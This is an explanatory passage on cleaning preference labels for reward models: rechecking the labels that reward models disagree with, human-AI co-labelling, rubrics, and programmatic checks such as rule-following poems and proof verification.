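A model can select labels for a person to check and leave the final decision to that person. Yeh and colleagues propose asking raters to look again when every reward model scores the response they rejected higher, and assigning extra raters to pairs on which the reward models are split. In HH-RLHF, the first rule would send about 12,000 pairs back to raters. If the 40 re-read pairs are typical, about half of those labels are clear mistakes, whereas automatic flipping would reverse all 12,000.

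Rechecking only the labels that the models disagree with saves people from re-reading the whole dataset. Checking some randomly chosen pairs as well would show how many errors the models miss. The rater who checks a label shouldn't know that the models disagreed with it, because that could sway the new judgement.

Ji and colleagues had people and AI label PKU-SafeRLHF together, and report that this made the labels much more consistent. That makes the labels more reliable but not necessarily more valid, since people may defer to the model.

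### Rubrics and automatic checks

A rubric breaks one vague judgement into specific questions. For the landlord message, the questions might be whether the text mentions the deposit, sets a deadline and avoids insults, with points for each. A language model or a person answers them, and the total becomes the reward. Whoever writes the rubric decides what matters and how much, but other people can read it and object, which is harder to do with an unexplained click.

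Clearer rubrics could help with many of the disagreements Yeh and colleagues found, since different criteria and thresholds accounted for 66% of the cases where re-readers disagreed. They would help much less with the 28% that involved subjective questions. For example, a rubric can require a travel suggestion to be affordable, but it can't determine whether the user would prefer a zoo or a shopping trip.

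Some requirements are simple enough for a program to check. Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer can have a model write one poem with this rule and one without it, then pair both with the prompt that includes the rule. The poem that follows the rule becomes the chosen response and the other the rejected one. In maths, a correct answer can be chosen and an incorrect one rejected. A program can verify every step of a formal proof, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question.

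These checks avoid the usual circularity because the program doesn't learn what is correct from raters or other reward models. But a program that checks the landlord message for a deadline won't detect an insult. Detecting insults takes a person or a language model, and both make the same errors that made the labels unreliable.
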